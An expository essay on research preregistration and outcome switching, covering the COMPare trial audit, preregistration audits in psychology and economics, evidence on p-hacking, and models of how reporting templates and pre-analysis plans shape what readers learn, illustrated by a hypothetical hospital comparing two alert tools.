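| Difference | What it would look like in the hospital's trial | COMPare's count |
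|---|---|---|
| Omitted | No figure for misses among all assigned cases | 386 (19 primary, 367 secondary) |
| Added | A figure for misses among scored cases, with no note that it was unplanned | 365 |
| Demoted | Misses among all assigned cases, planned as primary, reported as secondary | 4 |
| Promoted | False alarms, planned as secondary, reported as primary | 1 |
| Redefined | Misses within 24 hours when the plan said 48 | Included in the omissions and additions |

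These add up to 756 differences in 67 trials. The total is somewhat inflated because redefining one outcome can count as both an omission and an addition. In one hepatitis C trial, investigators planned to report a measure at up to eight weeks but reported it at two and four weeks, which counted as one omission and two additions.

### What the journals did

The articles omitted 20% of the 97 primary outcomes listed in the plans and 45% of the 818 secondary ones. Authors disclosed only about 14% of the outcomes they had added. Of the trials, 58 (87%) had at least one undisclosed difference from the plan.

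The team wrote to the journal about each of these 58 trials, generally within two weeks of publication, describing the differences without commenting on motives. Journals published 23 of the letters, with a median delay of 99 days.

| Journal | Trials | With a public protocol from before the trial | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Secondary outcomes correctly reported | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
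| *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) | 22 | 19 | 27 of 28 (96%) | 190 of 404 (47%) | 0 of 20 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 7 | 18 of 22 (82%) | 78 of 111 (70%) | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 3 | 24 of 34 (71%) | 141 of 218 (65%) | 16 of 20 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 0 | 4 of 9 (44%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 5 of 5 |
| *The BMJ* | 3 | 0 | 1 of 4 (25%) | 26 of 36 (72%) | 2 of 2 |

All five journals were on CONSORT's public list of endorsers. NEJM replied that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT.

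The *Annals* editors' most serious objection was that the team had compared some articles with the wrong document. They argued that early registry entries are often vague, outdated or mistaken, and that nobody routinely checks them against the protocol, which is the trial's real plan. An article could then follow its protocol exactly and still look as if the authors had switched outcomes.

For 38 of the 67 trials, the team could find no suitable protocol and used a registry entry instead. The results for primary outcomes fit the editors' explanation fairly well, because the journals with more public protocols also had more primary outcomes reported correctly. But better-documented trials may also have more careful authors, and two of the journals published only eight trials between them.

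NEJM's articles omitted more than half of the secondary outcomes even though 19 of its 22 trials had public protocols, so bad registry entries don't explain the omissions. The protocols may even have revealed more omissions, since NEJM's trials had about 18 planned secondary outcomes each, compared with about nine in the other journals' trials.

*Annals* also had no public protocol for any of its five trials, so readers could not check the trials against the document its editors preferred. One of its articles listed the protocol as available on request. When the team requested it, the drug company Gilead replied that the protocol was confidential, and *Annals* corrected the statement. In April 2016 the journal began requiring authors to submit protocols for publication, a change it said it had already planned.

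Across the five journals, authors left out 367 planned secondary outcomes and added 365 unplanned ones. *NEJM* and *JAMA* pointed to limited space, which is a reasonable concern when a trial has 18 secondary outcomes, but it would explain dropping outcomes better than it explains replacing them with a similar number of others.

*Annals* editors also warned against treating the original plan as unchangeable, since investigators often learn during a trial that an outcome was badly chosen. They do, but the COMPare team accepted any change that the authors disclosed. The editors' stronger argument was that the differences left the main conclusions intact. Goldacre and colleagues did not test whether the switches in their 67 trials favored significant results. They cite a 2015 review in which eight earlier studies had examined this, and switching favored significant results in about half the trials.

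NEJM's editors suggested that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, but the team needed between one and seven hours per trial to do so. The editors also made mistakes in their own comparisons. They told journalists that one article did report a planned outcome at "week 4", but the plan meant four weeks after treatment ended, and the article gave results from the fourth week of treatment.

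The team acknowledges that it made two errors among the 756 differences. There could be more, because *NEJM* and *JAMA* published none of the letters, so authors in those journals had less reason to look for mistakes.

### What the authors said

Twenty teams of authors replied to the 23 published letters. In a companion paper, *COMPare: Qualitative analysis of researchers' responses*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) report that eight teams clearly acknowledged a specific difference. Only one article received a correction for its outcomes.

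Some teams' replies contradicted their own articles. One team blamed the word limit for not fully describing two of its three primary outcomes, although its article included 16 unplanned outcomes. Three other teams apologized for not updating the registry afterwards, but an update would have made the current entry match the article and the change harder to notice.

The investigators in a blood pressure trial had a better argument. They said they had fixed their outcomes before unblinding, when investigators learn which patients received which treatment. Fixing outcomes by then protects against much of the bias that concerned the COMPare team, but the investigators still had to disclose the change.

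Another team objected to counting each time point separately. It had measured depression and anxiety repeatedly over two years, and the COMPare team recorded 21 added outcomes. Counting these as 21 switches exaggerates, since the authors probably made one decision about when to measure. But if they had reported only the time point with the best result, a checker who ignored time points would have missed the selection.

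### Audits in psychology and economics

Audits of psychologists' plans check sample sizes, exclusions and analyses as well as outcomes. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined every article that earned a preregistration badge in *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. They could use only 27 of the articles' 38 plans. Seven lacked basic details such as the sample size or the statistical analysis, and the auditors could not reliably identify or find the final version of the other four.

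Two of the 27 studies followed their plans in every respect, and in one other the authors disclosed every deviation. The remaining 24 had at least one deviation that the authors had not fully disclosed, and in nine of these they disclosed none. Deviations were most common in the analysis (18 studies, 13 without full disclosure) and the exclusion rules (17 studies, 12 without full disclosure).

Many of these deviations were small. One team had planned to test 80 children, accidentally recruited 81, and reported this. Other authors had not mentioned removing duplicate internet addresses because they considered it routine. Claesen and colleagues don't treat deviations as evidence of p-hacking, and they did not measure how much any deviation affected the results.

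The auditors also gave authors the benefit of the doubt when a plan was vague, so a precise plan was easier to violate. They sent their ratings to the authors and changed 14 of the 162 (9%) because of the replies. COMPare's known error rate is much lower, perhaps partly because checking whether a particular outcome appears in an article is a narrower task.

Economists and political scientists have similar problems. Claesen and colleagues summarize an audit by Ofosu and Posner of 93 plans from 2011 to 2016. More than a third of the papers departed from the planned hypotheses, and 18% contained unplanned hypothesis tests, which authors left undisclosed in 82% of cases. Claesen and colleagues also cite an audit of 20 gambling studies from 2017 to 2020, 65% of which had undisclosed deviations. For about 41% of the ratings in that audit, the plan or the article was too vague to tell whether the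 researchers had followed the plan.

*Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2024), the largest audit of its kind in psychology, compared 300 published studies with their plans. It reports inconsistencies in how researchers defined variables, collected data, chose a statistical model and drew conclusions. Van den Akker and colleagues conclude that studies often departed from their plans and often did not explain the differences. They recommend better training and more comprehensive templates.

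### When a deviation improves a study

Following a plan exactly can also produce a worse study. Suppose the hospital finds that pagers on one ward were switched off for a week. Counting every alert raised, as the plan requires, would credit both tools with warnings that no nurse received.

In *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*, Lakens (2024) proposes judging a deviation by its effect on the severity of the test and the validity of the conclusion. A test is severe if it would probably have exposed a false claim. A conclusion is valid, roughly, if the researchers measured the right thing and analyzed it appropriately. A deviation can raise or lower severity, and a less severe test may be worth accepting if it leads to a more valid conclusion.

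Lakens describes five situations in which researchers might deviate from their plan: unforeseen events, errors in the plan, missing information, incorrect statistical assumptions, and false background assumptions. The switched-off pagers are an example of the last, because the hospital had assumed that staff would receive every alert.

Rubin (2025) objects that allowing researchers to deviate from the plan after looking at their data raises the risk of a false positive by an unknown amount. Readers then can't tell how severe the test was, even though the researchers preregistered it. This is a problem when the new analysis replaces the planned one, but much less so when the researchers report both, because the planned analysis keeps its original error rate.

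Willroth and Atherton (2024) designed a standard table for disclosing deviations and recommend also reporting the results of the planned analysis whenever possible. The table has a row for each deviation, with its type, reason and timing, the plan's original wording, and the likely effect on a reader's interpretation. It also has a section for unregistered steps, which are decisions the plan should have covered but did not. The hospital's table might look like this, with some invented deviations.

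| Type and reason | Timing | Original plan | What the hospital did | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusions; oversight in the plan | During the trial, before anyone compared the tools | No exclusions | Left out 25 cases per tool in which the patient was already receiving end-of-life care; each tool had missed two of them | Upper limit stays at 1.3 points; Tool B still fails |
| Analysis; cases not independent | After staff opened the data, before they knew the result | Normal approximation for two proportions | Adjusted for patients who returned and entered the trial twice | Upper limit rises from 1.3 to 1.4 points; Tool B still fails |
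| Outcome; request from Tool B's maker | After the result was known | A case without a score counts as a case without an alert | Counted only the 12 misses on scored cases, out of 1,000 | Upper limit falls from 1.3 to 0.3 points; Tool B passes |
| Unregistered step | Before anyone compared the tools | No rule for the time of an alert | Used the time the tool raised it, not the time a nurse opened it | No case changes category |

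Excluding end-of-life cases makes the trial more valid, because an alert would rarely change those patients' care. Adjusting for returning patients corrects a false assumption and makes it slightly harder for Tool B to pass. The maker's request is different because it came after the result, favors the maker and reverses the decision. The hospital can publish the analysis the maker requested, but it should still apply the decision rule to the planned one.

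Authors who fill in such a table probably risk less than they fear. Willroth and Atherton asked psychology editors how a deviation would affect their view of a manuscript, on a scale from 1 (very negatively) to 5 (very positively). The average rating was 3.3 for a deviation the authors had disclosed and explained, and 1.3 for one somebody else discovered during review. Of the 170 editors surveyed, 34 answered, and they preregistered 60% of their own research on average, so other editors may be less tolerant.

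### The retraction of a paper on rigorous methods

Experts on preregistration can also misreport what they planned. In *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues (2024) asked whether failed replications come from poor use of good methods or from flaws in the methods themselves, and reported that new findings in psychology replicated at a high rate. Their coauthors included Nosek and Ebersole, who also co-wrote *The Preregistration Revolution*.

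The authors stated in the paper that they had preregistered their analyses. Two critics, Bak-Coleman and Devezer, disputed this in a formal comment to the journal, *Nature Human Behaviour*. Jessica (2024) recounts in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* that the journal investigated for more than seven months and then retracted the paper.

According to the retraction notice quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), the measures and analyses behind the claim in the retracted paper's title had not been preregistered. The notice also lists misstatement of the hypotheses the project was designed to test, incomplete reporting, and "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data".

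After the retraction, the paper no longer counts as a planned test of whether rigorous methods improve replication, though the retraction doesn't show that they fail to. The word "preregistered" probably made the paper more persuasive, and a reader could have discovered the problem only by opening the plans and looking for the analysis that the title was based on.

### Who checks, and at what cost

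COMPare assessed 67 trials, published over six weeks in five journals. Each took one to seven hours, for a total of between 67 and 469 hours. The team dropped its plans to continue because of the workload and the rejected letters. Goldacre and colleagues think journals could do the job with less work. An outsider must be almost certain before publicly accusing authors of misreporting, while an editor who notices a possible difference can ask them about it.

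Few journals seem to have a system for checking reports against their preregistered plans. In the survey by Willroth and Atherton, only 9% of editors said their journal told reviewers to check for deviations, and 3% said the submission system included a question about them for authors. Another 35% said there was no formal procedure, and 32% did not know. The editors estimated that they personally checked 65% of the time, but Willroth and Atherton did not ask how thoroughly.

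Software could do some of this checking. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) tested whether language models can identify when a reported outcome matches a planned one. It tested four open models, each small enough to run on a single graphics card, on 2,496 pairs of outcomes that a human had labeled. Some pairs require medical knowledge to judge. For instance, "glycaemic control" matches a planned measure of HbA1c, a blood test for long-term sugar levels.

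The best method, a vote among three models, classified 90% of the pairs correctly, but a program that always answered "different" would have scored 79%, because 79% of the pairs did not match. The F1 score for recognizing matching pairs was 0.78. Specially trained models had reached 0.87 to 0.90 in earlier work, but on data that still contained duplicate pairs, which probably made the task easier.

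Ajdovec and colleagues' figures imply that the vote missed about 7% of the pairs that differed and wrongly flagged about 21% of those that matched. False flags would be more of a nuisance in practice because most primary outcomes match. If the same error rates applied to COMPare's 97 primary outcomes, the program would flag about 21 of the 23 that authors misreported and about 15 of the 74 that they reported correctly. An editor could use the flags to decide what to ask authors about, but a flag alone would not justify accusing them of misreporting.

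The instructions also affected the results. Ajdovec and colleagues told the models that a reported outcome had to include every component of the planned one. This improved the performance of two models, but a third, Llama, applied the rule so strictly that the share of matching pairs it recognized fell from 58% to 33%. They also had models explain their answers and judged more than half of the explanations valuable, but about one in ten contained invented information.

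These models are far behind the best ones now available, which can read a whole protocol and article at once and may do much better. The test also covered only the matching step, with both outcomes already extracted from the documents. A complete checker would have to find the right version of the plan and recognize a disclosure wherever it appears. Better software won't help if the authors never published a protocol, or if they left several versions online without saying which was final.

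## Whether preregistration changes what gets reported

Undisclosed deviations are so common that a registered plan might make no difference to the results readers see. Researchers usually test this by comparing the share of positive results (significant results in the direction they hoped for) in studies with and without a registered plan. If presenters without a plan pick what to report, their studies should have more positive results. But a lower share among preregistered studies could also mean that their treatments worked less well, or that more careful people choose to preregister. Nobody has randomly assigned researchers to preregister and then followed what they published, so any difference these comparisons find could have other explanations.

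### Heart trials before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin's *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (2015) covers 55 trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute at more than $500,000 a year each. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8%) did. Investigators had registered all of the later trials and none of the earlier ones on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

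Chance would very rarely produce a gap this large, and the later trials contain a hint about its cause. In 12 of the 25, investigators reported a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. If they had been free to call that outcome primary, 12 to 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) could have claimed success, depending on whether the 12 include the two that succeeded on their declared primary outcome. That rate is almost the same as in the earlier period.

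But the dates are a problem for this explanation. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its entry came before publication, a much weaker standard than registration before the trial starts. Their tables show that 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, the year the registry opened, and two published their results that year. Those investigators can't have registered their primary outcomes when they first planned their trials.

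The kind of outcome also changed. The primary outcome was a measure such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery in 16 of the 30 earlier trials, but in only 4 of the 25 later ones. A drug can often improve such measures without preventing any deaths. This change doesn't explain the decline, because the share of trials with a benefit also fell among those that counted events such as deaths, strokes and heart attacks, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

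Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some other explanations for the decline. Investigators compared the treatment with a placebo about equally often in both periods (60% and 64%), so the later drugs did not face stronger alternatives. Publication bias, the tendency of significant results to get published more often, probably wasn't responsible either, because nearly all trials of this size get published. But improvements in ordinary heart care, which left a new treatment less to add, and the institute's greater involvement in running its trials could also have contributed. Kaplan and Irvin accept that their data can't show that registration caused the decline.

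Comparing trials from the same period avoids some of these problems. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* (2018) reports favorable primary results in 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89%) and 251 of 390 registered ones (64%). The timing of registration seems to have mattered much less. The share was 64% when investigators registered before first measuring the primary outcome and, calculated from the paper's figures, about 69% (42 of 61) when they registered afterwards. If advance commitment were the main cause of the difference, the share for late registrations should be closer to that for unregistered trials. Investigators who never register probably differ from the rest in other ways, although 61 late registrations are too few to be sure.

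*Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) describes the wider medical evidence as mixed. It cites one comparison that found no difference between registered and unregistered trials, and another, of trials in Cochrane reviews, that found larger effects in the unregistered ones.

### Registered Reports and ordinary plans in psychology

The largest gap in psychology is between ordinary articles and Registered Reports, which journals accept before the results exist. According to Wiseman and Watt, Scheel and colleagues (2021) found that the results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of ordinary articles and 44% of Registered Reports.

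Part of this gap must come from publication bias, which accepting articles in advance largely removes. If psychologists got positive results 44% of the time and never p-hacked, a positive result would have to be about 30 times as likely to be published as a negative one for 96% of published results to be positive. Known differences in other fields are much smaller. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a study of antidepressant trials in which 98% of positive trials were published, compared with 48% of negative ones. A bias of that size would raise the share of positive results from 44% to only about 62%.

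Something else probably contributed, and p-hacking is an obvious candidate. Researchers may also choose the Registered Report format when they expect a negative result, for example because they want to repeat a famous experiment they don't believe. Those researchers benefit most from a journal's promise to publish.

Careless work is unlikely to explain the negative results in Registered Reports. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 Registered Reports with 57 ordinary articles on similar topics. They rated the Registered Reports much higher on the rigor of their methods and analysis, and about the same on novelty and creativity.

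Van den Akker and colleagues found almost the same share of positive results in studies with and without ordinary preregistration. They matched each of 193 preregistered psychology studies that had earned a journal badge or a prize with a similar study that had not been preregistered. About 69% of results were positive in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. Effect sizes were slightly smaller in the preregistered studies, but chance could easily explain that.

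The preregistered studies did have larger samples, averaging 960 participants against 537. Their authors were also more likely to have done a power analysis (55% against 23%), which calculates how many participants a study needs to have a good chance of detecting an effect. Researchers who plan carefully may be more likely to preregister, but a form that asks about sample size could also prompt someone to do the calculation.

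The finding of no difference in positive results is imprecise. The 99% interval around it is consistent with a positive rate of about 55% to 79% in the preregistered group. That range excludes a gap as large as the one between Registered Reports and ordinary articles, but not a drop of ten percentage points.

The team also counted results differently in the two groups. In the preregistered studies, it looked up the result for each planned hypothesis. In the others, it counted nearly every test in the results section that the authors had not labeled as a check or as exploratory. Many of those tests were probably minor ones that researchers had little reason to p-hack. Including them would lower the positive rate for the studies without preregistration and could hide a real difference. Van den Akker and colleagues conclude that preregistration "did not appear to prevent P hacking", which is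 fair as long as readers don't take it to mean that preregistration has no effect.

### Registration with and without a plan in economics

The main registry for economics experiments does not require an analysis plan, so researchers can study registration and planning separately. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) did this in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, using 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials published in 15 leading economics journals from 2018 through 2021. Of the 83 articles with a preregistered trial, 44 had a plan attached and 39 did not.

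Without p-hacking or publication bias, the number of results should not jump just past the 5% significance threshold. In one of their tests, Brodeur and colleagues measured what share of the results close to this threshold were significant. Registration alone made almost no difference to that share. Among registered trials, however, it was about 10 percentage points lower when there was a pre-analysis plan.

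Another method estimates how many times as likely a significant result is to be published as a non-significant one. The ratio was 1.65 for registered trials and 1.67 for unregistered ones. When Brodeur and colleagues split the registered trials by whether they had a plan, it was 1.38 for those with one and 2.09 for those without.

These results suggest that a detailed plan helps and a bare registry entry doesn't, but the evidence for the plan is weaker than it first appears. In the test around the 5% threshold, trials with a plan did no better than unregistered trials. They looked better than registered trials without a plan partly because that group looked worse than the unregistered trials. Registering a trial is unlikely to make researchers p-hack more, so the groups probably differ in other ways. Brodeur and colleagues also found no benefit from a plan around the 10% threshold.

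A trial counted as preregistered if its entry came before the trial's listed end date. Only 29 of the 83 articles would have qualified if registration had been required before the trial started. About a third of the estimates in the registered articles concerned outcomes that the registration didn't mention. Randomised trials in economics also had relatively little publication bias to remove. The same method gives a figure of 4.72 for studies using instrumental variables, a technique for estimating causal effects without an experiment.

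Brodeur and colleagues wrote the plan for their own study after collecting the test statistics but, they report, before analyzing them. Because they can't prove that the plan came before the analysis, they ask readers to treat the study as exploratory. Their plan didn't include the comparison of trials with and without an analysis plan.

Economists have adopted preregistration quickly despite this uncertain evidence. In *Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics*, Imai, Toussaert and colleagues (2025) found that the number of published papers with a preregistered experiment in 19 journals rose from 7 in 2017 to 179 or 190 in 2023 (the paper gives both figures). In their survey of 519 experimental economists, 86% had preregistered at least one study. Respondents' main reasons were to signal credibility and to meet journal requirements, and researchers can do both with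 a very vague plan.

Respondents also placed more trust in a significant result if it came from a preregistered test. Imai and colleagues measured adoption and opinion, so their data can't show whether this trust is justified. If a registry entry without a plan has no effect on what gets reported, many readers may have little reason for their extra trust.

### What could reconcile the findings

Two other comparisons in psychology, by Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) and Toth and colleagues (2021), found moderate gaps. Both combined Registered Reports with ordinary preregistered studies. Wiseman and Watt suggest that the findings differ because some plans get much more scrutiny than others. They tested this idea in parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic abilities.

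The Koestler Parapsychology Unit at the University of Edinburgh has run a registry for parapsychology experiments since 2012. Its administrators review the plan for every study meant to test a hypothesis and almost always ask for changes. They then publish the plan, and the researchers can't edit or withdraw it once testing has begun. The registered studies supported 16 of 100 hypotheses, compared with 95 of 204 in unregistered studies from the same journals and years.

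| Comparison | Kind of preregistration | Positive results, preregistered | Positive results, not preregistered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered Reports | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues | Mixed | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Mixed | 64% | 79% |
| van den Akker and colleagues | Ordinary registries | 69% | 68% |
| Wiseman and Watt | Registry that reviews plans | 16% | 47% |

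The counting method differs between rows, so the gap within each row means more than the differences between rows. The pattern fits the idea that plans need outside scrutiny, but it depends heavily on the last row, which has other possible explanations. The registered studies in that row included any with results posted to the registry, published or not, while the unregistered ones all came from journals, so some of the gap is probably publication bias. Skeptics may also be more willing to submit to a strict registry. Watt helped found the registry, and 15 of its 53 hypothesis-testing studies had no posted results.

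Even 16% is high if psychic abilities don't exist, because tests at the 5% level should then succeed about 5% of the time. Wiseman and Watt mention possible flaws that a plan would not fix, such as participants picking up clues through their ordinary senses.

Vague plans could explain why ordinary registration seems to have so little effect. Brodeur and colleagues give the example of an economist who registers "health outcomes" and can later report whichever one improved. But in their data, registrations with specific outcomes showed no clear reduction in p-hacking, so vagueness may be only part of the explanation.

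Weak enforcement is another likely cause, because authors can depart from even a precise plan without disclosing it if nobody checks. In the survey by Imai and colleagues, 70% of economists said they look at the preregistration at least some of the time when they review a paper, which could still leave most papers unchecked.

Registered Reports deal with both problems and remove much of the motive to cheat, which ordinary registration leaves in place. These differences are enough to explain why the formats would have different effects, but nobody knows how much of the gap comes from each difference or from the kinds of researchers who choose each format.

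### The dispute over principle

Some critics doubt that preregistration would help much even if everyone wrote a detailed plan and followed it. Maziarz reviews several of their arguments and adds a new one in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* (2026). Szollosi and colleagues (2020) argue that a result is credible because a good theory explains it, so psychologists should work on better theories. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* (2022) similarly warns that a field could make all its findings replicable and still only accumulate unrelated facts.

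Rubin (2020) objects that readers don't need to know whether researchers chose a method before or after seeing the data, as long as the researchers demonstrate their integrity in other ways. Publishing the full data alongside alternative analyses might be one way to do this. Devezer and colleagues (2021) add that analyzing the same data more than once is not always a mistake, and that preregistration can make a poor study look rigorous.

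Defenders reply that preregistration was never meant to produce good theories. Nosek and colleagues want to separate predictions from explanations that researchers think of afterwards, so that p-values keep their usual meaning. Lakens says the purpose is to let others judge how severely a claim was tested. A common illustration is a man who shoots at a barn door and then draws a target around the bullet hole. He may be an excellent shot, but the hole is no evidence of his skill, because he would have drawn the target wherever the bullet landed.

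A dated plan helps a reader work out why a report contains one figure instead of another, because it shows which choices the presenter could still make after seeing the data. Maziarz cites a simulation by Simmons and colleagues (2011) in which freedom over five ordinary choices, such as which of two outcomes to use, raised the chance of a false positive from 5% to over 60%. Rubin is right that the date doesn't change the data. Tool B missed 12 of its 700 scored cases whether or not anyone planned to count them that way.

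Szollosi and Lakens are mostly answering different questions, because a precisely planned study can severely test a silly theory and a p-hacked study can support a good one. Rubin's alternative is a more direct challenge, because a reader may learn more from all the data and every reasonable analysis than from only a plan and a single planned result.

Maziarz accepts that a perfect plan would prevent ordinary p-hacking, but argues that researchers can choose the plan strategically, which he calls "pre-hacking". Journals reward findings that differ from earlier ones, and results often depend on small choices of design and analysis. An experienced researcher may know roughly which choices produce a large effect, and can register those. If many teams do this, the field will end up with contradictory results even if every team follows its plan honestly.

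Some of his examples involve companies. A company can find out which patients benefit most from a drug and register a trial that enrolls only them. It can also compare the drug with a sugar pill instead of an active placebo, which imitates the drug's side effects. Patients who notice a side effect such as dry mouth may guess they are taking the real drug, and their expectations can exaggerate its apparent benefit.

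Giving a drug only to patients likely to benefit is often good medicine, so the first example is not necessarily misleading. It becomes misleading when the sponsor advertises the result as if it applied to everyone. The placebo example is harder to defend if a suitable active placebo is available, and a preregistered plan would not correct it.

### A presenter with a motive to mislead

The case of Tool B's maker, which wants the hospital to buy its product, is a good test of these arguments. Appealing to better theory is of little use here, because a theory of why patients deteriorate can't determine whether the hospital should divide misses by scored cases or by assigned cases. That choice depends on what the hospital needs to know.

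Rubin's alternative would work if the maker gave the hospital a record of every case, because the hospital could then count the 21 and the 20 itself. But a maker that wants to mislead has a strong incentive to share only a summary. Even with the full records, the hospital would need someone with the time and skill to analyze them. Comparing the registered primary outcome with the reported one takes much less work, and the maker can't easily prevent it once the plan is public.

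A plan is most effective against a maker that relies on luck. A maker that can choose among 20 outcomes has about a 40% chance of a false positive in its favor, and an enforced plan with one registered outcome cuts that chance to 2.5%. Some evidence suggests that registration restrains motivated presenters in practice. Brodeur and colleagues cite Oostrom (2022), who found that registration requirements for drug trials reduced the bias due to who pays for the trial.

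A presenter could still register several studies and publish only the successful ones. Replication Index, a researcher's blog, discusses a dispute over seven preregistered psychology experiments that all had significant results. In a 2024 critique, Francis argued that so many successes were improbable. If each experiment had an 80% chance of success, all seven would succeed about 21% of the time, so this can easily happen without selective reporting. A registry that doesn't let researchers hide their plans would give readers better evidence than this calculation.

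Preregistration does much less to stop a maker that gets a favorable result through the trial's design. The maker can register "misses per scored case" and run a very large trial. Suppose the rates in the hospital's trial are the true ones, 1.7% of scored cases for Tool B and 2.0% of all cases for Tool A. With about 42,000 cases assigned to each tool, the maker would have an 80% chance of a significant result in its favor, even though Tool B misses slightly more patients overall. The p-value would be valid for the registered comparison, and the report would match the plan. The report might also persuade more readers than an unregistered study would, given how much the economists in the survey trusted preregistered tests.

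Lakens could reply that the plan at least exposes the maker's choice, so a critic can ask why the denominator leaves out 30% of the cases. This helps only if a capable critic reads the plan. A Registered Report guarantees such a reader before the trial begins, and the maker would have to change the denominator to get its plan accepted. An ordinary registry usually provides no such reader, and the hospital may see the plan only after the sales presentation.

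Among other remedies, Maziarz suggests multiverse analysis, in which researchers run many reasonable versions of an analysis and report them all. For the alert tools, that would mean showing misses per assigned case next to misses per scored case, so the maker could not hide the unfavorable figure by registering only the favorable one. But someone would still have to decide which versions count as reasonable, and the maker would have a strong interest in that decision.

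## Designing a template that does not itself mislead

Whoever decides which analyses a template must include gets much of the power that the presenter has lost, so Tool B's maker would like to help decide. This is more worrying if a badly chosen template is worse than none, which we can calculate with a small model.

### Five metrics and one reader

Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and there are five metrics for judging it. Each metric looks favorable with probability 0.7 if the product is good and 0.3 if it is bad, independently of the others. The reader concludes that the product is good if the report is favorable and bad if it is unfavorable.

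Let g be the probability that a good product gets a favorable report, and b the probability that a bad one does. The reader is right about good products with probability g and about bad ones with probability 1 − b, so overall the reader is right with probability (g + 1 − b)/2.

| What the reader sees | g | b | Reader is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One metric, which the presenter picks after seeing all five | 1 − 0.3⁵ = 0.998 | 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832 | 58% |
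| One metric, fixed in advance | 0.7 | 0.3 | 70% |
| All five metrics, and the reader goes by the majority | 0.837 | 0.163 | 84% |
| One insensitive metric, fixed in advance | 0.95 | 0.85 | 55% |

A presenter with a free choice can give a favorable report unless all five metrics are unfavorable, so the first row subtracts 0.3⁵ and 0.7⁵ from 1. Under the majority rule, a good product needs at least three favorable metrics, which has probability 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837. A bad product gets a majority with probability 1 − 0.837 = 0.163.

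When presenters can choose which metric to show, 83% of bad products pass because they have at least one favorable metric. The insensitive metric passes 85% of bad products and also fails 5% of good ones. A template that requires this metric is therefore slightly worse than no template, and readers may trust it more because it looks official.

Knowing that the presenter picked the metric doesn't help the reader much. If the metrics are interchangeable, a favorable report still makes the product slightly more likely to be good (about 55%), so the reader's best guess stays the same. But the reader could get to 70% without a template by naming one metric in advance and ignoring the rest.

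Requiring more metrics doesn't fix a template if they are all insensitive. If five independent metrics each look favorable for 95% of good products and 85% of bad ones, and the two kinds are equally common, a reader who goes by the majority is right only 51% of the time, because nearly every product passes. Requiring all five to be favorable raises that to 67%. The template author therefore has to consider the decision rule as well as the metrics.

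The model exaggerates the harm of free choice and the benefit of showing everything because it assumes the metrics are independent. If all five always agreed, the first three rows of the table would each give 70%.

A fixed template moves discretion from the presenter to the template author, who can do less with it. The template author can't exploit chance results, only lasting differences such as a tool's tendency to decline hard cases. Critics can also examine one template much more easily than thousands of reports.

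A template may be better than free choice even if its author is unreliable. If the author might choose either the ordinary metric or the insensitive one, the template is better on average as long as the chance of the ordinary metric is above 22%. If the other possible choice is instead a metric that carries no information, that chance has to be above 41%.

### How much choice to leave

*The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure* (Fishman and Hagerty, 1990) models a presenter who wants to influence a decision maker but can disclose only part of what they know. Whatever the presenter discloses must be true, and the decision maker understands the presenter's motive. The paper shows that the decision maker can do better when a rule limits which facts the presenter may choose from.

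The five-metric model helps show why the best limit sometimes leaves the presenter some choice. Suppose the template names some of the metrics in advance and lets the presenter show any one of them.

| Metrics the presenter may choose from | Reader is right, ordinary metrics (0.7 and 0.3) | Reader is right, demanding metrics (0.5 and 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 65.0% |
| 2 | 70.0% | 69.5% |
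| 3 | 65.8% | 69.4% |
| 4 | 61.6% | 67.4% |
| 5 | 58.3% | 64.8% |

With the ordinary metrics, letting the presenter choose between two leaves the reader no worse off. With demanding metrics, which even a good product fails half the time, the reader does better when the presenter can choose from two or three than when the metric is fixed. Good products get another chance after an unlucky result, and while the options are few, this outweighs the extra chances for bad products. This assumes there is room for only one metric. A reader with time for all five can do better still, so limited choice matters most for headlines and abstracts.

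*Optimal Pre-Analysis Plans*, which Kasy and Spiess first circulated in 2022, examines what the presenter should commit to. An analyst sees the data and chooses which statistics to report to a decision maker, who can't tell whether any were left out. Their interests differ, as when a drug company reports to a regulator. If the analyst sends no message before seeing the data, the decision maker can't use many otherwise good rules, because the analyst would get around them by reporting selectively. Such a message makes more rules workable and lets the decision maker benefit from what the analyst knows about the study.

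For hypothesis tests, Kasy and Spiess find that it is best for the analyst to register a valid test and for the decision maker to assume the worst about anything unreported. Under a majority rule, a tool's maker that reports two favorable metrics and leaves three blank would fail, because each blank counts as unfavorable, so leaving a cell empty never helps. The hospital's plan similarly counted an untraceable outcome as a miss for Tool B. The rule also penalizes presenters whose data are missing for innocent reasons, which gives them a reason to register tests they expect to be able to complete.

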